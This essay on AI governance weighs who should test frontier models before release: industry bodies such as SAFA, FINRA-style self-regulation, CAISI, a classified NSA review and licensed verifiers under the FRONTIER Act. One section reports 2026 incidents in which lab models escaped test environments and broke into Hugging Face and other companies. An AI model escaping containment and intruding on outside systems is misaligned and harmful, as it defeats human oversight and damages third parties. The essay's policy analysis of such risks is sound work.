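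The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, gives some evidence that developers differ in care. A panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies. Elon Musk's xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed, scoring 0.65, 0.47 and 0.33 on a scale where an A is 4.0. For DeepSeek's V4 and Mistral's Large 3, the institute found no published mention of any test for help with biological or chemical weapons, or with cyberattacks. Neither company had published a safety framework, which sets out what a developer tests for and how it will act on the results. xAI had a framework and had tested its Grok 4.1 model in both areas, but one reviewer wrote that its risk assessment had "gaping holes", and no procedure connected a dangerous result to a decision about release.

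The grades are better evidence about what companies disclose than about how dangerous their models are. They rest mainly on published documents, and none of the three failing companies answered the institute's questionnaire. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice and that it can't verify what companies claim. It also let reviewers decide how to weight the 37 indicators, some of which have little to do with catastrophe. xAI's failing grade for current harms, for example, reflected criticism that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors, which is appalling but doesn't show whether Grok could help with a weapon. Another indicator gives companies credit for a policy position, endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute did give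 reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by the voluntary commitments common in America.

An F therefore means a company hasn't shown the public that it tests its models adequately. That gives others good reason to test the models, but little reason to assume they would fail. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was also some months behind the leading American models on most measures, so it may do less harm than a more capable model from a more careful company.

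The index also has evidence from the leading companies about how competition affects caution. Anthropic had the highest grade, a C+. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause by themselves if their models approached a dangerous level, and that some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. This supports the claim that competition puts a company at a disadvantage if it is careful alone. It also counts against treating the leading labs as the careful group that needs protection from everyone else. The reviewers found that almost no company, whatever its rank, had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

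Not all outside developers are careless. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes the first open-weight model from the American start-up Reflection. Reflection tested for signs that Beam might help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks, or might escape human control. Two security firms, Gray Swan and Irregular, also tested it before release. By Reflection's own figures, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. But anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the refusals away. Reflection also had about 10,500 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips for one stage of training, so its example doesn't show that a company of Larch's size could afford the same tests. Still, this newcomer arranged outside testing without being judged by the leading labs it competes with.

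### The leading labs' own incidents

The most serious documented incidents of 2026 involved the leading labs' own models. In July, OpenAI models escaped their closed environment during a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic then reviewed its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. Meta disclosed an incident soon afterwards.

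In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to report them. They support a bill that would create licensed private assessors, so they have a position to defend. Their point is fair for Anthropic's break-ins, which had gone undetected for months, but less convincing for Hugging Face, whose own security team had noticed the intrusion.

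These incidents don't show that outside models are safer, because a short list of known cases is weak evidence for ranking developers by safety. The leading labs have the most capable models, and a weaker model might have failed to break in anywhere. These labs also disclosed what happened, while a more secretive developer could have had similar accidents without anyone hearing of them.

The incidents strengthen the case for assessing frontier models, since Hugging Face and the other companies had no say in whether the tests were worth the risk. They also greatly weaken any case for exempting the incumbents, whose own models were responsible for all the break-ins. A scheme that tested only outside models would have prevented none of them. Testing everyone's models just before release might not have helped either, because the break-ins happened during the labs' own tests.

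Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a kind of regulation that fits this problem better. Their rules would apply to large developers as companies, perhaps to any that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research, and could cover what happens inside the company as well as what it releases. One of their reasons is that a threshold based on the computing power used in training can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, was better at coding than many frontier models but almost certainly used too little computing power in training to count under the California bill they examined. A spending threshold would cover the incumbents first, but it would leave out Larch even if Larch had found a cheap way to build something dangerous, so it can't fully replace the assessment of outside models.

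The break-ins also raise doubts about the labs' competence as assessors. A lab that can't keep its own model inside a test environment might fail to contain Larch's model too. A government laboratory or a private auditor might not do better, but a lab should have to show that its test environment is secure before it tests other people's models.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw the model or repair its safeguards. Defenders can still learn about its dangers from later tests, but testing can't change who has the model.

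Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that the gap between "the controllable frontier and the lawless openly diffused frontier" is shrinking. He was commenting on AISI's measurements, which do show a shorter lag. But Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it benefits if people think of closed models as the controllable ones. In July, the month he wrote this, OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face. A company that keeps a model's weights private can stop the model after something goes wrong, but only if it notices the problem.

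Delaying an open-weight release also delays its benefits. A hospital that may not send patient records to another company can run an open-weight model on its own computers. Users can adapt the model to their work and rely on it for years, since no provider can change or withdraw it. AISI lists these benefits and adds that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights.

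We can compare the two sides with a rough calculation. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *d* the probability that a test would detect the danger, *H* the harm that blocking the model would prevent, and *C* the cost of testing and delay. A test before release is worth its cost if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*

Suppose that *p* is 1%, *d* is 90% and *H* is $10 billion. The test prevents an expected $90 million of harm, so a delay that costs Larch and its users $20 million is worthwhile. Now suppose that people can already download an equally capable model. Most attackers would use that one, so blocking Larch's model might prevent only a tenth of the harm. The expected benefit falls to $9 million, less than the cost of the delay. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of false alarms. So the fact that nobody can recall the weights doesn't justify a delay when the marginal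 risk is small.

A pass before release can also go out of date. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt at a cyber range, and found that performance would probably still improve with more. An attacker with a larger budget, or with tools invented later, could get more from the same weights than the assessor did. A cautious assessor of an open-weight model will therefore want a margin of safety, which means delaying or blocking some models that would have done no harm.

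The safety argument does not settle who should assess outside models, because a government unit or a private auditor can also test a model before its release.

### Where the expertise is

Hatheway reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, and that most researchers who could evaluate a frontier model work for the labs that build them. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the US government's "dearth of technical expertise". Freedman and Hadfield want assessment to happen outside the labs but agree that most of the expertise is currently inside them. Labs also see how customers try to misuse their products. OpenAI publishes regular reports on malicious uses it has stopped.

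Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Much private computing power belongs to companies that rent it to anyone who pays, and testing a model takes far less of it than training one. AISI estimated that a cyber range run with Anthropic's Opus models costs about $85, so ten runs would cost about $850. Staff and test design probably cost more. The labs know what their own customers attempt, but intelligence agencies and public health laboratories know things about attackers and diseases that no AI company does.

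Assessors outside the labs have also done good work. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the institute's purpose as building scientific capability inside government. UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3's abilities and safeguards before its weights were due for release, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that they found the safeguards didn't block work on cyberattacks. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, led the biology trial, with two senior authors who also work there or at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Zhang's study came from a data company, a biosecurity organisation and two universities.

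A defender of the labs' role could answer that many outside assessors depend on the labs. Hatheway notes that METR gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and computing credits from labs it works with. Organisations without such relationships often can't get full access. This is a serious problem for anyone assessing the incumbents' models, but a much smaller one for anyone assessing Larch's model, because the leading labs don't control access to it. Larch can hand over the weights itself, and after release anyone can download them.

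The assessor may still want help from the labs. It needs their models for comparison, as UK AISI and CAISI did when assessing Kimi K3, and their engineers may know better ways to draw out a model's abilities. So the claim that testing depends on expertise inside the labs is partly true, but the labs have no monopoly on that expertise. Access to the incumbents' own models is what outside assessors most often lack.

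### Lending expertise without holding the verdict

If the first four steps are roughly right, somebody competent should assess dangerous models before release, and the labs have knowledge that would help. They could describe attacks they have seen, lend engineers, donate software and computing power, and explain why they think a test is too easy. They could do all this without setting the pass mark, deciding whether Larch's model has met it, or ordering Larch to wait. To justify giving the labs a share in those decisions, the argument needs a further premise that their knowledge is available only if they hold some of the authority.

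The biology trial shows that this isn't generally true. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading labs, helped pay for it. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. The researchers registered their main question before the participants began, and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group, so a funder would have found it difficult to change the result. But two funders each had a representative on the advisory board, which considered the dangers of publishing the study and authorised its publication. A funder that can't change a result may therefore still have some influence over whether it is published, which a small developer would also want to know.

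Labs also cooperate with assessors they don't control. AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and CAISI has testing agreements with several developers. These agreements are voluntary, so a lab could withdraw if it disliked the results, but they show that labs will provide some help without having a say in the outcome.

A better argument for giving labs authority is that judging a model takes skill that experts can't write down. An expert may see that a model failed a task because of a faulty tool, or that a harmless-looking answer contains the one step an attacker needs. An official who receives only the expert's conclusion can't check it and will usually accept it. The lab then decides in practice, while the official signs the decision and takes the blame. Senator Blumenthal warned about this danger in 2023.

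But the argument is about how much the official needs to know. The assessor needs enough staff of its own to repeat the important tests, question the lab's engineers and sometimes overrule them. If it can't, giving the lab formal authority would at least make clear who had decided, but Larch's competitor would still be judging Larch's model. Freedman and Hadfield think a steady demand for independent verification would draw engineers and security researchers into the work. That would take years, and dangerous models may arrive sooner. In the meantime, an assessor may have to borrow people from the labs. It could ask them to run a test or explain a result without asking them whether the model should be released.

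## Industry bodies that would write or run the tests

A lab can lend engineers to an assessor without having a say in what happens to a rival's model, but the main industry proposals of 2026 would give labs a larger role. They are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. A self-regulatory organisation is funded by an industry and writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government agency. FINRA is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency that can reject its rules. The AI proposals differ in how much of this arrangement they keep, and some have no supervisor.

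### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis proposed a federally supervised Standards Body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He gives no numbers in his essay, but Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he wanted most members to be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He doesn't say who would choose the independent members. They would be less free if the labs picked them and could replace them than if officials appointed them for fixed terms.

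Industry would provide most of the body's funding, because the body would need to pay for scarce experts and a great deal of computing power. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would work with it on national security tests.

Any model that scored high enough on the body's chosen benchmarks would count as "Frontier-class", whether it was American or foreign, open or closed. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. Hassabis wants the body to update the benchmarks regularly as AI improves, but he doesn't say whether the qualifying score would rise. If it rises with the best models, the body would eventually exempt models as capable, and as useful to an attacker, as those it would test today. If it stays the same, the scheme would cover more and more small companies as the technology gets cheaper, eventually including Larch.

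At first, the body would develop its tests in consultation with the frontier labs and revise them perhaps every quarter. Later it would write its own private tests, so that developers couldn't tune their models to known questions. The change would also make competition fairer, because until then the founding labs will know the tests better than a newcomer does and will have tried them on their own models, which would help them even if they didn't cheat.

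Most of the proposed tests concern cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. But Hassabis would also use the assessments to ensure good practice, such as putting a hidden watermark in AI-generated images. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model may be able to remove the code that adds the watermark, so a strict watermarking rule would favour companies that host their models. Giving credit for monitoring customers' accounts would also favour those companies.

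Labs would submit their models for voluntary review up to 30 days before release. The reviews would become compulsory once the testing had proved "effective and robust". Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that, and he describes no appeal for a developer whose model fails. A bad review would embarrass Larch under the voluntary system, but once reviews were compulsory, it would shut Larch out of the American market until the model passed.

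Thirty days of testing need not be a burden, since a developer can prepare for its launch in the meantime. A second review after a failure would be a greater burden, and Hassabis sets no time limit for one. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks" (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026). At that pace, a small company's model may be out of date if a second verdict takes two months.

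### How the government dropped out

The White House considered a version with a strong supervisor. The SEC would have overseen the new body, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, according to a Bloomberg report that Fortune described in July. Fortune noted that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. That makes it a legally convenient choice, but its experience is with financial markets, not computer intrusions or viruses. Giving the job to a better-suited agency would probably require Congress to act.

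The fullest account of what happened next is Li Jia's (李佳) article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn and based on The Information's reporting. Officials had drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI developers use, publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. Congress was also making little progress ahead of the November elections.

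The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three labs began their discussions before Amodei's September essay calling for a slower pace of development. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The first report of SAFA came nine days later. The labs had first wanted federal oversight, as Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, but now planned their own body, still modelled on FINRA.

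According to Li, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, accredit auditors, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and specify how labs should carry out their existing promises. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted SAFA to add more, but nobody had settled how the two would divide the work.

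These functions carry different risks for an outside developer. Incident reports mainly concern the members' own conduct, and they would be useful after the summer's break-ins. Accreditation is riskier, because a body that decides who may audit can exclude auditors its funders find too strict, or approve ones who are harsh on open-weight models. If SAFA also ran the tests, Larch's competitors would be paying for the tests of Larch's model.

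Larch would probably not be among the first companies covered. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, and Li reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round. They could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. That spares them some early costs, but the rules may be finished before they have a say. The terms of membership were still undecided.

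ETV Bharat reported that the labs had also approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House, to be chief executive, and had contacted Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, the founder of the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Li adds that nobody had yet formally contacted some of the people on the list. All four know the subject or the government well, but Larch would have reason to ask when Christiano would step aside, given his seat on the OpenAI Foundation board.

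SAFA had probably not started work by early December 2026. The September reports gave a target of the end of the year or early 2027, and December news covers other arrangements. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) described Hassabis, who stopped running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, as a supporter of international standards and a new set of voluntary principles. It didn't mention SAFA.

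Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI made some of the same promises in September, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about internal controls and outside auditors. They agreed to hire an auditor and form an internal monitoring team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. Each company will therefore have an auditor before there is any common rule about who is fit to be one, and SAFA could fill that gap.

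### Companies that regulate one another

A proposal published before Hassabis's essay would keep the government in charge. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026), a law student at Harvard, starts from the problem that a careful lab loses business to a careless one, and proposes a law that binds all the labs to rules they help to write.

Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every AI company above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join a self-regulatory organisation. The agency would choose the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded to work on safety, as that organisation. Every major frontier lab except xAI belongs to the forum, according to Thomas, but it has no legal power. The plan would let it fine a company, suspend a model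 or, in an extreme case, bar the company from operating.

Each member would have a seat on the Forum's board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members. If independent directors had to be a majority, as the SEC currently requires at FINRA, a board with a dozen members' seats would need at least 13 independent directors. Labs would also lend research and safety staff to the committees that write the audit rules.

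Major rules would need the agency's approval after public comment. Smaller changes, including updates to the benchmarks, could take effect at once, though the agency could suspend them later. This would let the Forum keep up with the technology, which Congress can't do. But changing a benchmark can be a major decision. If, the week before Larch's release, the Forum changed the score that triggers extra tests, Larch might miss its launch before the agency could review a complaint.

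Thomas gives the example of a lab whose model scores above a threshold on a test of biological risk. The lab would have to run further safety tests before release, and if the results were poor, it would have to fix the model or keep it off the market. If the lab released it anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the lab, and the agency could go to court if the Forum did nothing. The agency would also make the final decision on penalties, because the US Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give to private parties.

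The companies would "regulate each other" mainly by writing rules together and paying people to enforce them. Their engineers wouldn't normally examine and judge a rival's model. The companies would still have much more influence than under a Californian bill to license private assessors, which the federal FRONTIER Act also proposes. Thomas criticises the Californian bill for giving AI companies no direct part in setting standards, but a small developer might see that as an advantage.

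Thomas accepts that leading firms could write rules that protect themselves, but he thinks the risk is low because frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance would hardly matter. The argument is good when applied to a competitor with billions to spend, but weaker for a company that finds a cheap way to reach the frontier, though his thresholds might exempt such a company altogether. It also doesn't address rules that are cheap to follow under one business model and nearly impossible to follow under another. Thomas relies on public comment to expose such rules, which would help if the outsiders already exist and can spare someone to read the drafts.

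### FINRA's record

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, which comes from industry fees. Thomas describes the SEC as supervising FINRA at nearly every stage. The SEC sets requirements for FINRA's board, approves or reverses its rules, and hears appeals from firms it has punished. A firm that loses its appeal can go to federal court. A brokerage firm can't trade securities without joining FINRA, so FINRA controls entry to the industry as well as enforcing rules on its members.

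An AI body would have far fewer funders than FINRA, whose 3,000 member firms pay an average of roughly $430,000 each. Large firms pay more than small ones, but few could threaten FINRA's budget by leaving. If three labs shared SAFA's costs equally, any one of them could remove a third of its funding by leaving. A lab could also leave a voluntary SAFA at any time, while FINRA's members can't leave and stay in business as brokers.

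Legal powers and steady funding haven't always made FINRA, the brokers' regulator, strict. The law professor Andrew Tuch found that it rarely sanctioned investment bankers, who advise companies on mergers and on selling shares. This doesn't prove that FINRA was lenient, because the bankers may have behaved well or their clients may have preferred to sue. But investment bankers are among the most powerful people in the industry FINRA regulates, and an AI body would regulate almost only powerful companies.

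A 1994 scandal is more worrying for outsiders. Dealers on the Nasdaq stock market had been avoiding prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when competition might have reduced it to 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged prices would have paid an extra $125. FINRA's predecessor owned the market and regulated the dealers, but the practice continued until outside researchers noticed it. Thomas recounts that the SEC then required a more diverse board with seats for the public.

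Thomas treats such scandals as lessons for designing a new body, and argues that officials could watch a dozen AI labs more closely than thousands of brokers. He cites Bernie Madoff, whose enormous fraud went unnoticed among so many firms. But Madoff had once been chairman of Nasdaq, and his standing may have protected him more than the number of firms did. Almost all the members of a small AI body would also be well known.

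Thomas reports that the SEC has compared self-regulation with the alternatives and consistently concluded that the expertise, flexibility and lower cost of self-regulation outweigh the risks of capture and protectionism. This supports supervised self-regulation, though the SEC was partly judging its own system. It gives little support to SAFA, which would have no supervisor to require public seats on its board after a scandal. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, fathomai discusses FINRA and ICANN, the body that manages internet names and began under delegation from the US government, and similarly concludes that private governance without public authority soon reached its limits.

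### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that same year to inspect one another. About every two years, an INPO team that includes engineers on loan from other plants spends a week or two at each plant. The team watches operators, examines maintenance and training, and looks for habits that lead to accidents, then grades the plant. INPO keeps its reports from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

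The executives had good reason to want strict inspections. Another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against every plant in the country. Private insurers offer only $500 million of cover, according to Thomas. When an accident costs more than one plant's insurance will pay, the federal Price-Anderson Act requires all the reactor operators to contribute. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

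INPO also had a powerful government agency behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but peer pressure alone brought little change. In 1987, the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put its criticisms bluntly to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

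AI labs share a reputation to some extent. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, pressure for common standards grew on all the labs. But no law makes Anthropic pay for OpenAI's accidents, and an accident at one lab may bring customers to another. In 1979, most American electricity companies were regional monopolies, so an inspector from one plant had nothing to gain if another closed. But a Google engineer who inspected Anthropic would be examining a direct competitor. Shared liability might make the labs stricter with one another, but it wouldn't remove the temptation to treat an outsider unfairly. It might increase that temptation, because the labs would also be paying for the outsider's mistakes.

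The United States also has no AI agency with a standing power to close a lab or withdraw a model's licence. The government did intervene twice over new models in the summer of 2026, so the threat is real, but labs can't easily predict when officials will act. Fear of regulation can lead an industry to regulate itself well, but it can also produce a body whose main purpose is to keep regulation away. City Journal quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor as saying that companies regulate themselves partly "to stave off federal or state intervention". A private body that succeeds in doing so loses the outside pressure that made nuclear operators take INPO's criticisms seriously.

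INPO is also a precedent for a narrower task than the one the AI plans propose. Its inspectors judge how existing members run their plants, while the commission decides whether a new reactor may operate. An AI version could send engineers to check whether a lab's test environments are secure, which would have been useful before the summer's break-ins. But INPO is not a precedent for letting Larch's competitors decide whether Larch may release its first model.

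### The critics and the labs' answers

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the labs of forming a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to limit competition, usually by fixing prices, producing less or keeping others out. Cohere competes with the three labs for business customers, so Gomez has an interest too. He doesn't seem to object to outside testing itself, since BetaKit reported that Cohere also signed the Paris call, and so agreed to some independent testing of its models.

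SAFA's reported functions don't include setting prices or limiting output, so the charge partly depends on what the body becomes. Hassabis suggested that his standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the danger were serious enough. That might be wise, but it would also be an agreement among leading competitors to release new products more slowly, so it may need an antitrust exemption. Outsiders could catch up during the slowdown unless it bound everyone above the threshold, in which case the leaders would keep their lead.

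Hassabis's essay partly addresses the risk of protecting incumbents by proposing to exempt weaker models and give open-source developers board seats. Any organisation could also become a Frontier Lab by building a good enough model. In September, Altman called for common standards and, according to Li, named monopoly and a loss of control as the worst outcomes of AI. These assurances would be more convincing if SAFA had adopted them as rules, since Li also reports fears that it will exclude competitors, particularly open-source developers, from setting the standards.

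Zuckerberg's alternative is for each company to answer for its own products, with no private or public body in control, as ETV Bharat reported. This would protect Larch from its competitors' judgement, but it wouldn't protect a hospital if Larch were careless. Zuckerberg's opposition also helped to stall the version with government supervision while the three labs went ahead without it. An unintended result may be that an outside developer faces the same industry body with no SEC to appeal to.

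Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects to leaving government out. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he argues for ensuring that the labs' decisions serve the public interest. He accepts industry standards. In a 2024 Brookings article, he and Blair Levin called for government to act "less as a dictator of practices and more of an overseer". Their example was the American Medical Association, which sets standards for doctors that courts use to decide who is liable for harm.

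The example also suggests how a private AI standard could bind companies that never agreed to it. If courts came to treat SAFA's rules as the measure of reasonable care, Larch could lose a lawsuit for ignoring them even though membership was voluntary. Whether that would be good or bad depends on whether the rules are sound or mainly describe how the founders already work.

The labs reply to Wheeler that they asked for government oversight and didn't get it. Hassabis's and Amodei's plans both included it, and Chris Lehane of OpenAI has called on the government to create formal standards and a regulator. This is a fair defence of starting without the government, but it doesn't justify letting the founders control membership, accreditation and the thresholds in the meantime. They could hand that control to independent directors without waiting for Congress.

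## Government reviewers and licensed private assessors

Under other schemes, government officials or private assessors they license, rather than the labs, decide which models are dangerous. By late 2026, the European Union had a binding law of this kind, while the United States had voluntary reviews and several competing proposals. Any of these schemes would address the main worry about SAFA, which is that Larch's competitors run the body that judges Larch's model. The competitors could still influence the judgement, though less openly.

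### CAISI's agreements with the labs

In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had been working with CAISI since 2024 and renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the tests, and some testing can take place in classified facilities. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

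CAISI can't block a model. Its findings help a developer make voluntary improvements, so the developer has little need to appeal. But the agreements give the companies that signed them an advantage. Google can learn about a problem privately and fix it before launch. Z.ai, which had no such agreement, had already released GLM-5.2 when CAISI tested it and published the results.

Congress has never given CAISI permanent legal standing, so an administration can easily change its leaders or its purpose. In the spring of 2026, a new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and had given up Anthropic shares to join CAISI. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk in March after it refused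 to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. An assessor led by a former lab employee may favor that lab, but a government that removes him during a dispute with the lab also puts pressure on the assessor. Either bias could hurt a small developer.

### The 30-day review and its secret threshold

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that created another voluntary review. Three agencies, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), were to build a classified test of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* explained. A developer can ask the government whether its model counts and, if it does, can give the government up to 30 days with the model before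 sharing it with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure and want to strengthen their defences. The order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or clearance, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

The public may wait much longer than 30 days. According to the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, general release typically follows a period when only trusted partners have the model. If that period also lasted a month, Larch would start selling its model two months after handing it over. Larch could refuse to take part. The review also covers only hacking, so it would exclude a model that might help with a biological weapon but not with a cyberattack.

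*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the administration finalised the details in August. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it still had not published them on 10 September. A developer therefore couldn't tell whether its model qualified, or check a decision that it did.

Mingyan Liu criticises this arrangement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also gives no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, such as the risk that attackers might learn from them. The case for keeping the qualifications for trusted partners secret seems much weaker,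 because early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable.

Liu would have government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while the agencies kept the final decision. The centres' contracts restrict their work for anyone else, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Liu accepts that another reviewer would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. The centres would catch more errors if they also ran their own tests instead of only checking the NSA's.

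### Three tiers of developer in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan for private assessors is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and larger developers have more duties.

Any developer of such a model would have to publish a report on it by the time of release and tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over the previous three years, would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check that it was following the plan. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at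 least $10 billion spent, would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a government-licensed private assessor, to judge whether the plan was good enough.

A company has to exceed both the revenue and the spending figure to enter a tier. A start-up that spent $15 billion before it sold much would therefore be exempt from review by licensed verifiers, even if it had one of the most capable models in the world. Larch would have no duties unless it reached the computing threshold. But if the rule is read literally, Larch might reach that threshold by adapting a very large open-weight model, because the count includes the computing used to train the original model. It would then have to publish a report but wouldn't need an auditor.

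A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them, but only Congress could lower them. This is a serious weakness, because dangerous abilities will probably become cheaper to build, and more of the models that have them would then fall outside the law. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, presents the narrow coverage as a way to spare start-ups, which it would do mainly by leaving their models unassessed.

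### What a licensed verifier would do

The bill does not list tests, so an organisation seeking a licence would propose its own tests and methods. The Under Secretary would have to find that these were adequate and that the organisation was independent of the AI industry. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises this flexibility because technical standards written into law could soon be out of date. However, a company could also choose the verifier whose methods best suited its models.

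The verifier would ask whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough that its models' expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident would count only if the model helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaped control. This test resembles the safety case that Gary Marcus proposed to the Senate in 2023, which also weighed harms against benefits. The verifier's test may favour established products, because a company with millions of users can show benefits that a newcomer can only predict.

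The bill also restricts arguments about marginal risk. A developer needn't count the danger of information that people can already get in much the same form elsewhere, such as from a textbook, unless the other source is another AI model. This avoids the odd result of blocking the first of two equally dangerous models and allowing the second. But the rule would count against a model that added almost nothing to what attackers could already download.

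Verifiers would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any failings, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the plan was adequate. The company would also have to publish the report, with sensitive parts removed. If the company refused to make the corrections, the bill itself provides little remedy beyond publicity unless a catastrophe was imminent, though Commerce could make some corrections compulsory by regulation. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model of verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to act early.

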